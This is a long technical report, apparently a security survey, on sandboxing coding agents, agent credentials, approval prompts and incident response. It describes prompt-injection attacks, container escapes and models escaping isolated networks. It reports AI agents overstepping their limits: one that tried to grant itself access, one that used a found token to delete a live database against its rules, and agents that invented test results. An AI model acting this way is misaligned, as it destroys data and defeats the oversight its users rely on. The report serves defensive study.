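The microVM starts faster than Docker, even though it provides stronger isolation. Start-up time matters most if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. Running 30 commands in separate Docker containers would add about nine seconds of start-up time, while keeping one container open for the whole session would require only one start-up.

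Isolation can also slow a program while it runs. In one test, the database program Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed in Docker, while Sandlock made no measurable difference. When Sandlock had to check each message, it added about 35 microseconds to a network exchange, which is trivial compared with the at least a tenth of a second that a call to a language model takes.

A flaw in a shared kernel can let malware escape an operating-system sandbox or a container. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model and recommend a microVM for running hostile programs from different customers on one machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. Prasakis argues that a microVM is stronger than a container because the agent can't contact the host's kernel directly, but concedes that a microVM is harder to compare with Apple's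 built-in sandbox. A sandbox's settings can matter more than its type. For example, a microVM that shares the user's whole home folder protects those files less than an operating-system sandbox that permits access to only one project.

### What coding agents isolate by default

Codex and Claude Code both use operating-system sandboxes on a developer's computer, but only Codex's is on by default. The table compares the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* with Anthropic's documentation from October 2026.

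| Default | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The same, once the sandbox is on |
| Network access for commands | Off | With the sandbox on, the user normally has to approve each new site |
| Windows without a Linux layer | Has its own sandbox | Has no sandbox |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Permission rules control the program's built-in file and web tools, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, a user has to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, as Anthropic recommends.

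Even with the sandbox on, commands can read most files on the computer, including those that hold credentials. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to write their own. Until they do, only the network limit keeps malware from sending those files out.

Users can lose some of the sandbox's safeguards without noticing. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set it to quit. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to run it again outside. A rule that already allows the command also approves this retry, so a user who once allowed a download tool to run without prompts may also have allowed it to run without network limits. Companies can switch off both behaviours for all their developers.

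Codex users can also give up more protection than they intended. Turning on network access lets commands contact any address unless the user also turns on a proxy with a list of permitted sites. A single option, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

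Both products protect their own settings from sandboxed commands, even in a project folder those commands can change. Under Codex's documented defaults, the attack from the Downloads folder should have needed approval to change settings for the whole computer and to download the package. That supports the researchers' advice to leave the sandbox and approval prompts on. But Codex's list of protected files doesn't include AGENTS.md, so malware in the sandbox could still leave instructions there for a later session.

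Sandboxing varies widely among other coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls Codex's sandbox the most serious effort among them. Mistral Vibe had no sandbox in July 2026, and OpenCode relied on permission rules alone. Hermes also had no sandbox of its own, but it could run commands in six kinds of outside environment.

### Ransomware in a container with one shared folder

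Suppose a developer runs a coding agent in a container. The agent can write to the project folder on the developer's computer but can't access any other folder there. A proxy lets it contact only the model's provider, a package registry and GitHub. The agent installs a malicious package, which starts encrypting files.

| Target | Can the malware encrypt or delete it? | Can the malware steal it? |
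|---|---|---|
| Files in the project folder | Yes | Yes, by uploading them to GitHub |
| The project's history, if stored in the same folder | Yes | Yes, in the same way |
| The copy of the project on GitHub | Only with a credential that can change it | Only with a credential that can read it, unless the copy is public |
| Other files on the developer's computer | No | No |
| The company's file servers and backups | No | No |

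The answers assume that the container works as intended and has no access to Docker's control socket. The network limit doesn't stop encryption, since a program like JadePuffer's ENCFORGE can encrypt files without a connection. It also might not stop malware that gets its code from a language model, because the agent's own model provider has to be on the list of allowed connections.

The file limit prevents most of the damage. The malware can't encrypt the rest of the disk because the container can't access it, and it can't spread to the company's servers because the proxy blocks those connections. The malware also can't take passwords from the developer's browser. The developer can discard the container and restore the project from a copy that the malware couldn't reach.

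The theft would be harder to deal with. The malware can read the source code and any passwords in the project, then upload them to a GitHub account the attacker controls.

Malware could add a few lines to the project's code instead of encrypting files. Those lines would have the developer's full access if the developer later ran the code outside the container. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to several files that run automatically, such as shell start-up files, but it can't block changes to the code the agent is supposed to edit, so someone has to review that code before it runs outside the sandbox.

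### Ways around the limits

People often put secrets inside the sandbox because the agent needs them to log in to services. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of one organisation's agents found 12 keys for online services in a shell start-up file. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login.

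*Caging the Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the real key in a separate program that adds it to a request after the request leaves the agent's container. SideKernel does this for the Claude login, and Claude Code can do it for other credentials. Malware may still be able to make requests with the key while it runs, but it can't steal the key to use later. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available only while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

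Permitted websites can receive stolen data. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the site's name, and Anthropic warns that data can leak through a broad permitted site such as github.com. A program may also be able to give the proxy a permitted name and then connect to a different site.

A proxy can close some of these routes by decrypting the traffic and checking each request. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system whose rules can match the site, the page and the type of request, so a company could allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads. The software in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including passwords. The system can also tighten the rules after the set-up phase. Before the agent runs its first command, the system closes every connection opened under the old rules.

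A list of permitted sites can also be long. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents with a list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. Anyone who approves such a list has to consider what each site lets visitors upload.

Control sockets can undo isolation completely. JadePuffer's agent escaped from its container through Docker's socket, and Anthropic warns that allowing this socket in Claude Code's sandbox effectively gives access to the host. Docker commands don't work inside that sandbox, so developers who need them have to let them run outside it. The agent may then be able to edit a file that tells Docker what to start, and have Docker start what the agent chose with the user's full access.

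Isolation software can have flaws of its own. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw that let a specially made container reach the host's files. The flaw was in runc, a program that many container systems use. The paper also lists two flaws in Claude Code. One could let a project's code run, and the other could leak the user's keys, both before the user had agreed to trust the project. Developers have fixed all three flaws.

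Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition with a category for coding agents, also demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules required attacks to work through ordinary use, and excluded those that only persuaded the model or needed permission checks to be turned off. The usual advice to leave the safeguards on would therefore not have been enough to stop these attacks.

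Models can find weaknesses in sandboxes too. Rashidi cites SandboxEscapeBench, a test in which capable models found and exploited flaws researchers had deliberately put into containers. The test doesn't measure how often real containers have such flaws. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises 2026 disclosures that models at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic got onto networks they were supposed to be isolated from. During Anthropic's security tests, models compromised systems at three other organisations.

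### Why many people work without a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Only 26 (38%) were using a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

The survey is informal, and Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a startup community and a university course. A third of them worked in security, so sandbox use may be lower among developers in general. Some of the 26 respondents who used Codex may have answered incorrectly because they didn't know its sandbox is on by default.

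Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. These complaints put pressure on sandbox developers to relax the limits. SideKernel, which Prasakis designed to be easy to use, can block every outside address except Anthropic's, but users can't yet choose a list of other addresses to allow. A developer who needs one package registry therefore has to allow all network connections.

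A sandbox can also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic points out that Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking for permission each time. Skipping these requests is reasonable if the sandbox holds nothing valuable, but if the user has given the sandbox broad access, they lose a chance to stop a harmful command.

Some users rely instead on lists of forbidden commands, which are a poor substitute. Rashidi reports that a tool called ShellSieve tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and could get around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the method. A sandbox doesn't have this problem, because the operating system checks what a program tries to do, however the command is written.

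Broad permissions are uncommon in published settings for coding agents. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public projects with such settings and found a security exposure in 15.4%, but most of these projects had only failed to specify a fixed version of an MCP server. In 6.2%, the settings or a skill approved a broad range of commands in advance, such as any Python program. In Claude Code, approving a command in advance in the settings can also let it run outside the sandbox after it fails inside.

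Explicit limits seem to be rare too. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found declared permission limits in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files (0.5%), compared with 33% of the files that automate software builds on GitHub. The paper describes its method of detecting these limits as fragile. Many users probably keep their limits in personal settings, which neither study had access to.

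Both studies examined files rather than running agents, so they don't show how often a sandbox is misconfigured in practice. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) tested running systems, but only two. Both systems let agents run any code with excessive privileges, open any file and connect to outside addresses.

An owner can check for some of these mistakes with a harmless test. Anthropic suggests having Claude Code try to create an empty file outside the permitted folders. The user has to ask the agent to do this, because a command the user types directly usually runs outside the sandbox. *Arctic-SWE* describes an automatic version for cloud servers. Every sandbox tries at start-up to reach an internal address that should be blocked, and the job stops if it gets a response.

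## Agent identities, credentials and human approval

A sandbox limits what an agent can do on the computer where it runs, but much of an agent's work happens in mail services, databases and cloud accounts. These services decide what to allow by checking the credential sent with each request. An attacker who obtains a powerful credential can therefore do damage that the sandbox can't prevent.

### Borrowed logins and long-lived keys

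The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use its owner's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as already common and compares it to sharing a password with another person. The agent can then reach everything its owner can, and services can't tell the two apart. If Ava's agent uses her login and a database is deleted, the log shows only that her account deleted it, not whether she did it herself, she asked the agent to do it, or the agent followed instructions in an email she had asked it to read. After an attack, investigators have to treat every action under her name as suspect.

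People often share logins because the proper way is slower. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who can read a file that Alice controls and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can give Carol permission. If Alice is away, Bob is more likely to give Carol his login than to wait. An agent's user is in the same position when a service has no simple way to give the agent access to one folder for one afternoon.

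Developers often give an agent an API key instead, which is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service in place of a password. The key doesn't prove who is using it, so it works for anyone who has a copy, from any computer. It also tends to give access to the whole service, and many keys stay valid until someone replaces them. NIST warns that people leave keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs, where malware can find them. If a thief has already copied the key, removing the malware from the infected machine doesn't stop the thief from using it.

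Agents can also find other people's credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. A company that gives its agents very little access can still be exposed if old keys are left where the agents work.

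### From a person's request to a short-lived token

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and lend it a small part of a person's authority for each task. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to propose a change to her company's cloud servers.

1. The company registers the agent under its own name and gives it a way to prove its identity. SPIFFE, an existing standard for identifying programs, can do this.
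2. Lena signs in herself. The company's login service then issues the agent a token that names both her and the agent, so the agent never needs her password. This is called delegation, and a standard called OAuth Token Exchange supports it.
3. The login service makes the token narrow. It allows the agent to read the current server settings and open a proposed change, works with only one service, and expires after ten minutes.
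4. The login service binds the token to a secret key on the agent's machine, so that a copy of the token is useless without the key.
5. The cloud service checks the token on every request and records both names in its log.
6. If something goes wrong, the company revokes the token or the agent's whole identity, and Lena keeps her own login.

Let P be the set of actions Lena may take, A the set the agent may take for anyone, and T the set that the token covers. The agent may then do only what is in all three:

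allowed actions = P ∩ A ∩ T

If Lena may delete servers but the agent may not, she can't get the agent to delete one for her. If the agent may propose changes for every department but Lena may do so only for her own, she can't use it to propose changes for other departments.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this arrangement for agents that work for one person. He would also make proposing a change and applying it separate permissions, and put an agent's proposals through the same review as a person's. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business rather than for any one employee, so Thakker would have it run only under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and change only labels and routing.

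The formula resembles the Conflux rule, which also takes the overlap of several people's permissions. But Conflux counts everyone whose information influenced the agent, while delegation counts only the person who made the request. If Lena's agent reads a malicious document, the attacker can still misuse anything the token allows. Delegation doesn't prevent the attack, but it limits the damage and shows which agent caused it.

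### What binding and short lifetimes protect

An ordinary token works for anyone who presents it. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a pair of matching keys. The agent's machine creates the pair and keeps one key secret. The token contains a fingerprint of the public key, and the agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the request's web address, so an attacker can't reuse the signature at another address.

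In the Downloads folder attack, a planted file made Claude Code send its login token to the attacker's server. If the token had been bound, the attacker couldn't have used the copy to take over the account. The attacker's server could still have answered in place of the model and sent the harness malicious tool calls, because that doesn't require a stolen token.

| What the agent holds | Where a stolen copy works | How long it works |
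|---|---|---|
| Long-lived API key | Anywhere | Until someone replaces it |
| Short-lived token | Anywhere | Until it expires, often within minutes |
| Short-lived token bound to a machine | Only with that machine's secret key | Until it expires |
| Nothing, because a proxy adds the credential | There is no copy to steal | Not applicable |

These protections all guard against the copying of credentials, but malware on the agent's own machine may be able to use the secret key or send requests through the proxy for as long as it runs. A short token lifetime also hinders an automated attacker less than it hinders a person. JadePuffer's agent developed an escape from its container in under five and a half minutes, well within the lifetime of a ten-minute token.

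A refresh token lets a program obtain new short-lived tokens without asking the user again. Thakker warns that if it is stored beside the short-lived token, a thief can take both and keep renewing access.

Thakker also sees problems with proxies that attach credentials to an agent's requests. A proxy that does this for any request becomes a confused deputy itself, because a hijacked agent can use it to send credentials anywhere. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs can't show which of them acted. Storing the credentials on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret to another place on that machine. Thakker therefore recommends that the proxy verify each agent separately, obtain a short-lived credential for each call, and send it only to approved destinations.

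### Revoking access

A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the company has revoked it. For revocation to take effect immediately, the service has to check with the issuer or receive updates from it. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the organisations that supported "machine-speed revocation" in comments to NIST. That speed makes sense for attacks in which an agent can correct a failed login within 31 seconds, but the company can't revoke a token in response to an attack until the attack is detected.

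Companies also have to know which identities exist. John Fiske, who chairs a group on digital identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, points out that agents can exist for seconds or indefinitely and that people can copy them in large numbers. A company may shut down an agent but forget its identity, leaving a working credential that nobody watches. An agent may also gain new abilities while its permissions stay the same, which Fiske calls "identity drift". For instance, permission to edit documents becomes riskier if the agent can later run the code in them.

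### NIST's ten design tenets

In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still asking how agents differ from other software and what information should identify an agent. The centre received around 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. In that article, Galluzzo said respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or make a more radical change, and that more of them favoured adapting.

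NIST published ten tenets on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Booth wrote them with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the ten require together:

- Every agent has an identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and others can trace it to whoever launched it.
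- An agent gets as little access as possible, for a limited time, and the organisation can take it away.
- The system keeps what an agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter and that reveals tampering.

An ordinary test shows why the third requirement matters. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes an agent that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the access directly. Nobody had attacked it or told it to do this. If the agent had been using a shared administrator account, the attempt could have succeeded and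 looked legitimate in the log.

NIST calls guardrails, here mainly measures that steer the model or filter its text, "insufficient" on their own. According to the August post, guardrails that rely on the model alone can't yet deal with all the new security problems. Agents work fast, combine tools and often use borrowed credentials, so a model that follows one malicious instruction can do a lot before anyone notices. A permission check outside the model still applies after a malicious instruction has got through. NIST's position is therefore close to David C's, though NIST emphasizes identity more.

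The tenets describe a goal more than existing products. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. The August post doesn't match the gaps to particular tenets, but it describes unfinished work in several areas they cover:

| Area | What already exists | What is still unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of company agents | SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 | Newer standards for programs that work across several systems |
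| Identity of consumers' agents | Ordinary user logins | Credentials for an agent that are bound to its user, which the FIDO standards group is working on |
| Narrow access | Rich Authorization Requests, which can name one action on one resource | Carrying the limits along when one agent passes work to another |
| Human approval | Prompts in individual products | Any common standard for when and how to ask |

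The consumer case looks hardest. A bank can require its own agents to identify themselves, but it has little control over a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell that agent from the customer if the agent has the customer's password. NIST says the secure method will have to be easy to use, or people will keep sharing logins.

NIST next plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples, based on laboratory tests with commercial products. Until then, there is little evidence of how well the tenets work when an organisation applies all ten, or what they cost.

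### How the tenets stop a confused deputy

According to NIST, preventing a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. Suppose Ben asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document. The document contains hidden instructions to give the supplier access to the finance folder, and the model follows them.

If the agent uses an administrator account, the request succeeds because the administrator can share any folder. With delegation, the file service checks Ben's permissions instead. This stops the attack if Ben isn't allowed to share the finance folder, but he may work in finance and have that permission.

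Least privilege covers that case. Ben asked only for a summary, so the token lets the agent read one document and share nothing. But if the agent can request a wider token, the hidden text could instruct it to claim that the summary requires one. Policy separation prevents this by keeping the rules for issuing tokens outside the agent, where the model's reasoning can't change them.

Ordinary software can make a deterministic decision by comparing the request with the rules, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Here, it rejects the request because the token doesn't allow sharing. If another language model applied the rules instead, the supplier could try to persuade that model too.

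The combination fails if the legitimate task requires the dangerous permission. Suppose Ben had asked the agent to share the folder with everyone listed in the supplier's document. The token would then have to allow sharing, and the software would have no basis for rejecting a false name on the list. Ben might notice the name if the system showed it to him before sharing the folder.

### Why approval prompts wear out

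Many agents ask their user for approval before they take certain actions. A hijacked model can't take those actions without the user's consent, but this protection depends on the user reading the request and recognising that it is harmful.

NIST expects people to stop reading an agent's approval requests if they come too often. It compares the problem to an established attack on logins, in which someone with a stolen password sends repeated confirmation requests to the owner's phone until the owner accepts one. Users who are constantly interrupted by an agent could similarly get into the habit of clicking "allow" just to get the work done. The comparison is reasonable, but NIST gives no figures for how often users approve agents' requests.

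Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 50 times a working day, and one request in 10,000 is malicious. Reading each request for 20 seconds takes about 17 minutes a day, and the user sees a malicious one about once in 200 working days. Nearly all of that reading seems wasted, so it would be natural for the user to stop reading carefully. Repeated malicious requests increase the risk. If the user wrongly approves 5% of them, and each decision is independent, an attacker who can trigger 14 such requests has a better than even chance of getting at least one approved.

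Careless approval by users matters less if good rules stop most attacks first, as they did in the Progent tests that simulated a user who approved everything. Those tests don't show what real people would do.

Some users avoid approval prompts by approving a broad range of commands in advance, as Kapner and colleagues found in some public projects, or by letting the agent approve its own commands, as in Milanov and Khlaaf's demonstration. Automatic approval is convenient, but it means the prompt no longer limits what the agent can do.

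### Approving something harmful that sounds harmless

Even a user who reads every approval prompt can approve an attack, because the model may write the prompt's explanation after reading the attacker's text. In the earlier bug-fix example, the agent could ask to install "the package needed for the tests" based on the false README. The user has no better information unless they investigate the package. In the Downloads folder attack on Claude Code, the planted file described the attacker's server as a company's internal gateway, which an employee could easily believe because many companies have one.

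The harness can help by writing the approval prompt from the actual tool call. "Send customers.csv to an address you have never used" is more useful than the model's statement that it is sharing the report with a partner. For a package, the prompt could show the publisher and the date of the first release. These details wouldn't reveal malicious code released through a well-known publisher's stolen account, as happened with Nx.

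Requests that each look harmless can also combine into an attack. A user might allow an agent to collect log files and later allow it to upload a diagnostic report, without realising that the report contains passwords from the logs. The approval prompt for the upload should therefore show where the report's contents came from, which requires the kind of tracking that CaMeL and FIDES do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) includes a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask the user for more details during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. The protocol's guidance is not to use elicitation for sensitive information, but a malicious MCP server could do so anyway.

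The system also has to verify that a person gave the approval. The opinion piece on verified users points out that a confirmation doesn't prove that a person approved if the agent can click the approve button itself, as an agent that operates a screen might. For high-risk requests, it recommends something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device) or a biometric check. Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the identity company iProov, is concerned about agents that have a valid passkey login but no proof of what the user intended. A passkey can show that Ben agreed to something, but the system also has to record exactly what he saw.

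### Approving a bounded plan in advance

NIST suggests that fewer, better approvals could reduce fatigue, and mentions "flight plans" that AI companies are developing. With such a plan, the user approves a set of actions before the agent starts, and ordinary software restricts the agent to those actions.

Suppose a user wants the totals from 30 invoices in a spreadsheet. An agent that asks before opening each message and writing the file would need 31 approvals. A plan could instead allow it, for one hour, to read this month's messages from known suppliers and write one named spreadsheet, but send nothing. If an invoice contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the harness refuses without asking the user, because otherwise an attacker could trigger as many prompts as they liked.

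The agent has to propose the plan before it reads any untrusted text, or an attacker can influence what the user approves. CaMeL applies the same principle with its fixed programs. The plan also has to be specific, because approving "install whatever the project needs" lets whoever wrote the project choose the packages.

In the opinion piece's example of a very narrow approval, an employee called Emily asks the company's assistant for permission to view a customer's dashboard. The workflow finds the right dashboard, checks that Emily may request access and shows her exactly what it will submit. Once she confirms, it records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request. The permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and the request system accepts it only once. If the connection fails and the agent resends the request, the system returns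 the original tracking number instead of creating a second one. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

This works because the workflow has every detail before Emily confirms. Someone fixing a bug doesn't know in advance which files and packages the agent will need, so the plan has to allow broad access or change along the way. Asking for approval only when a change widens access, as Progent does, would probably keep the number of prompts down.

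### Which decisions to leave to a person

Officials disagree about how much a person can supervise AI agents. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection says a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would give agents few privileges rather than his own, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

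Rojas is probably right about routine steps, where a tired reviewer adds little to a good rule. Phogat's position is stronger for actions that are hard to undo or that depend on knowledge the software doesn't have. The following division is one reasonable way to apply both views:

| Action | Who or what should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file the task clearly needs | A rule | Prompts would be frequent and nearly always harmless |
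| Running a project's tests | A sandbox without secrets | A user can't judge unfamiliar code from a prompt |
| Installing an unknown package | Someone who can check the publisher and code | The user may have only the attacker's explanation |
| Applying a change to live servers | A second engineer | A mistake can stop the business |
| Sending confidential data or money to a new recipient | The person responsible, with a passkey | Backups can't undo theft, and payments may be hard to recover |
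| Giving a person or agent more access | The owner of the data | It makes every later mistake more damaging |
| Deleting backups | Nobody through the agent | Ordinary tasks don't need it, and ransomware does |

A user should be able to refuse an approval request without losing the whole task. If the only choices are to approve an unclear payment or throw away an hour of work, many people will approve it. The agent could instead finish the rest of the task, leave the payment as a draft and let the user check the recipient by phone.

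## Detecting an attack, stopping it and restoring data

Approval prompts can only stop actions that go through them. On 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database without asking anyone. There was no attacker, but malware with the same access could have done the same thing.

### The PocketOS deletion

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, that was doing routine work in a test copy of the company's systems. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token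 to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.

The agent assumed the volume belonged only to the test copy and sent a single request. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, apparently along with its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. The project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

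Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Both now delay deletion by 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes that the request only made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but also that Railway now delays deleting such backups, which suggests the request did delete them.

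PocketOS may have been lucky. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same interface, and a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

### Signs of mass encryption or deletion

Ransomware usually encrypts many files in a short time, and well-encrypted data looks random. Monitoring software can look for both signs, along with mass renaming and deletion. In a November 2026 alert, CISA also recommended watching for disabled security tools and abnormal outgoing traffic, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. An attempt to delete backups is a better sign of an attack than a burst of file changes, because hardly any ordinary task requires deleting them.

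An agent's normal work can look much like an attack. An agent that reformats a project's code may rewrite every file within seconds. One that compresses old reports produces random-looking files and then deletes the originals, as ransomware does. The monitor can make fewer mistakes if it has a description of the agent's task, but almost any change could fit a vague request.

Attackers can also avoid a burst by encrypting only a few files, as the prototype by Raz and colleagues did in one run. Decoy files that no task needs can help detect this, because a change to even one of them is suspicious.

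The agent is a poor source of warnings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 68% of the harmful cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11% it made false claims, such as inventing test results.

The model chose a wrong action in 130 of the 290 reports and followed an attacker's planted instructions in 21. Mistakes are probably easier to notice than hidden attacks, so the true proportions may differ. Still, a company that prepares only for attackers would miss much of the damage that people report.

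### Logs the agent can't alter

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken. The model generated this "confession" after the event, so it's weak evidence of what led to the deletion. Investigators need a record of what the agent read and which tool calls it made.

The harness should send this record to a separate machine as the agent works, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. It should log each tool call before running it, or a call that destroys the agent's machine could go unrecorded. CISA similarly recommends a separate, tamper-protected system for logs.

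The harness can't record everything. One shell command can start a program that changes thousands of files, so the operating system has to log those changes. At PocketOS, Railway's log would be the best record of which token the agent used. If a company tries to reconstruct an incident by giving the agent the same task again, the agent may do something else. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop raised this problem.

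### A cap of 20 file changes a minute

A cap on the rate of changes limits how much an agent can damage before someone stops it. If the cap is *r* changes a minute and the agent is stopped *t* minutes after its first harmful change, the loss *L* is at most:

L = r × t

With a cap of 20 files per minute and detection after five minutes, the agent can damage at most 20 × 5 = 100 files. This assumes that the alarm stops the agent at once. If it takes another ten minutes to find someone with the authority to act, the maximum rises to 300.

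The file system or storage service has to enforce the cap, because a program started from the shell can bypass a counter in the harness. The cap also has to cover all of a company's agents together, because otherwise an attacker who controls ten of them can damage 1,000 files in the same five minutes.

The cap also slows legitimate work:

| Job | Files changed | Minimum time at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
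| Fix a small bug | 5 | 15 seconds |
| Sort a year's invoices into folders | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Rename a photo archive | 12,000 | 10 hours |
| Install a large set of packages | 30,000 | 25 hours |

Raising the cap to 1,000 a minute would cut the package installation to half an hour, but up to 5,000 files could then be lost in five minutes. A better option would be to exempt folders that hold only replaceable files, such as downloaded packages. For other bulk jobs, the owner could take a snapshot (a saved copy of the data at one moment) and lift the cap for one folder until the job is done.

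A cap on file changes only slows the damage if nobody detects the attack. With a cap of 20 files a minute, ransomware that starts at six on Friday evening could encrypt 74,400 files by eight on Monday morning. A cap also counts every change equally, however serious it is. The PocketOS agent made only one change, so no cap on the number of changes would have saved the database. Large deletions need a delay instead, even when there are only a few.

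The cap on file changes doesn't prevent theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, an attacker could take 3.75 gigabytes in five minutes without using any of the 20 permitted changes. A separate cap on outgoing data would help protect large archives, but not passwords, which are only a few bytes long. Attackers usually steal data before encrypting it, so the theft may be over by the time an alarm goes off.

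### Stopping the agent and its credentials

The US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published advice on stopping agents in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The advice is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them.

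To stop an agent, the operator automatically shuts down the affected run, pauses similar agents and revokes any credentials the agent accessed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also call for shutdown rules in case a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Without such rules, an attacker could disable the monitor and let the agent carry on.

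Disconnecting the agent's computer may not be enough to stop an attack. Participants in the NIST workshop pointed out that an agent can work through several connected services, so containment also has to cover its permissions. The PocketOS agent used a token that PocketOS had never assigned to it. Revoking only the agent's own login would have left that token working, so an automatic response should revoke every credential the agent could have read.

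Automatic shutdown also has risks. A false alarm can interrupt a legitimate job halfway and leave the data inconsistent, and an attacker who learns what triggers the alarm can set it off to stop a company's agents. When the evidence is weak, blocking deletions and outgoing connections while a person checks would do less harm than shutting down every agent.

The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The PocketOS incident probably fits this definition. An incident in which a prompt injection makes an agent encrypt files doesn't, because the definition counts the attacker's text as an instruction. The distinction may help developers study why agents misbehave, but a company losing files needs to revoke the same credentials in both cases.

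### Systems that undo an agent's file changes

Several systems save checkpoints of an agent's work at intervals so that the user can return to an earlier state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the checkpoints in Hermes and Cline, two agents that save a project's files. The table adds three research systems.

| System | What it saves | When it saves | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Project files and task history | After file changes and terminal commands, by default | Files outside the project |
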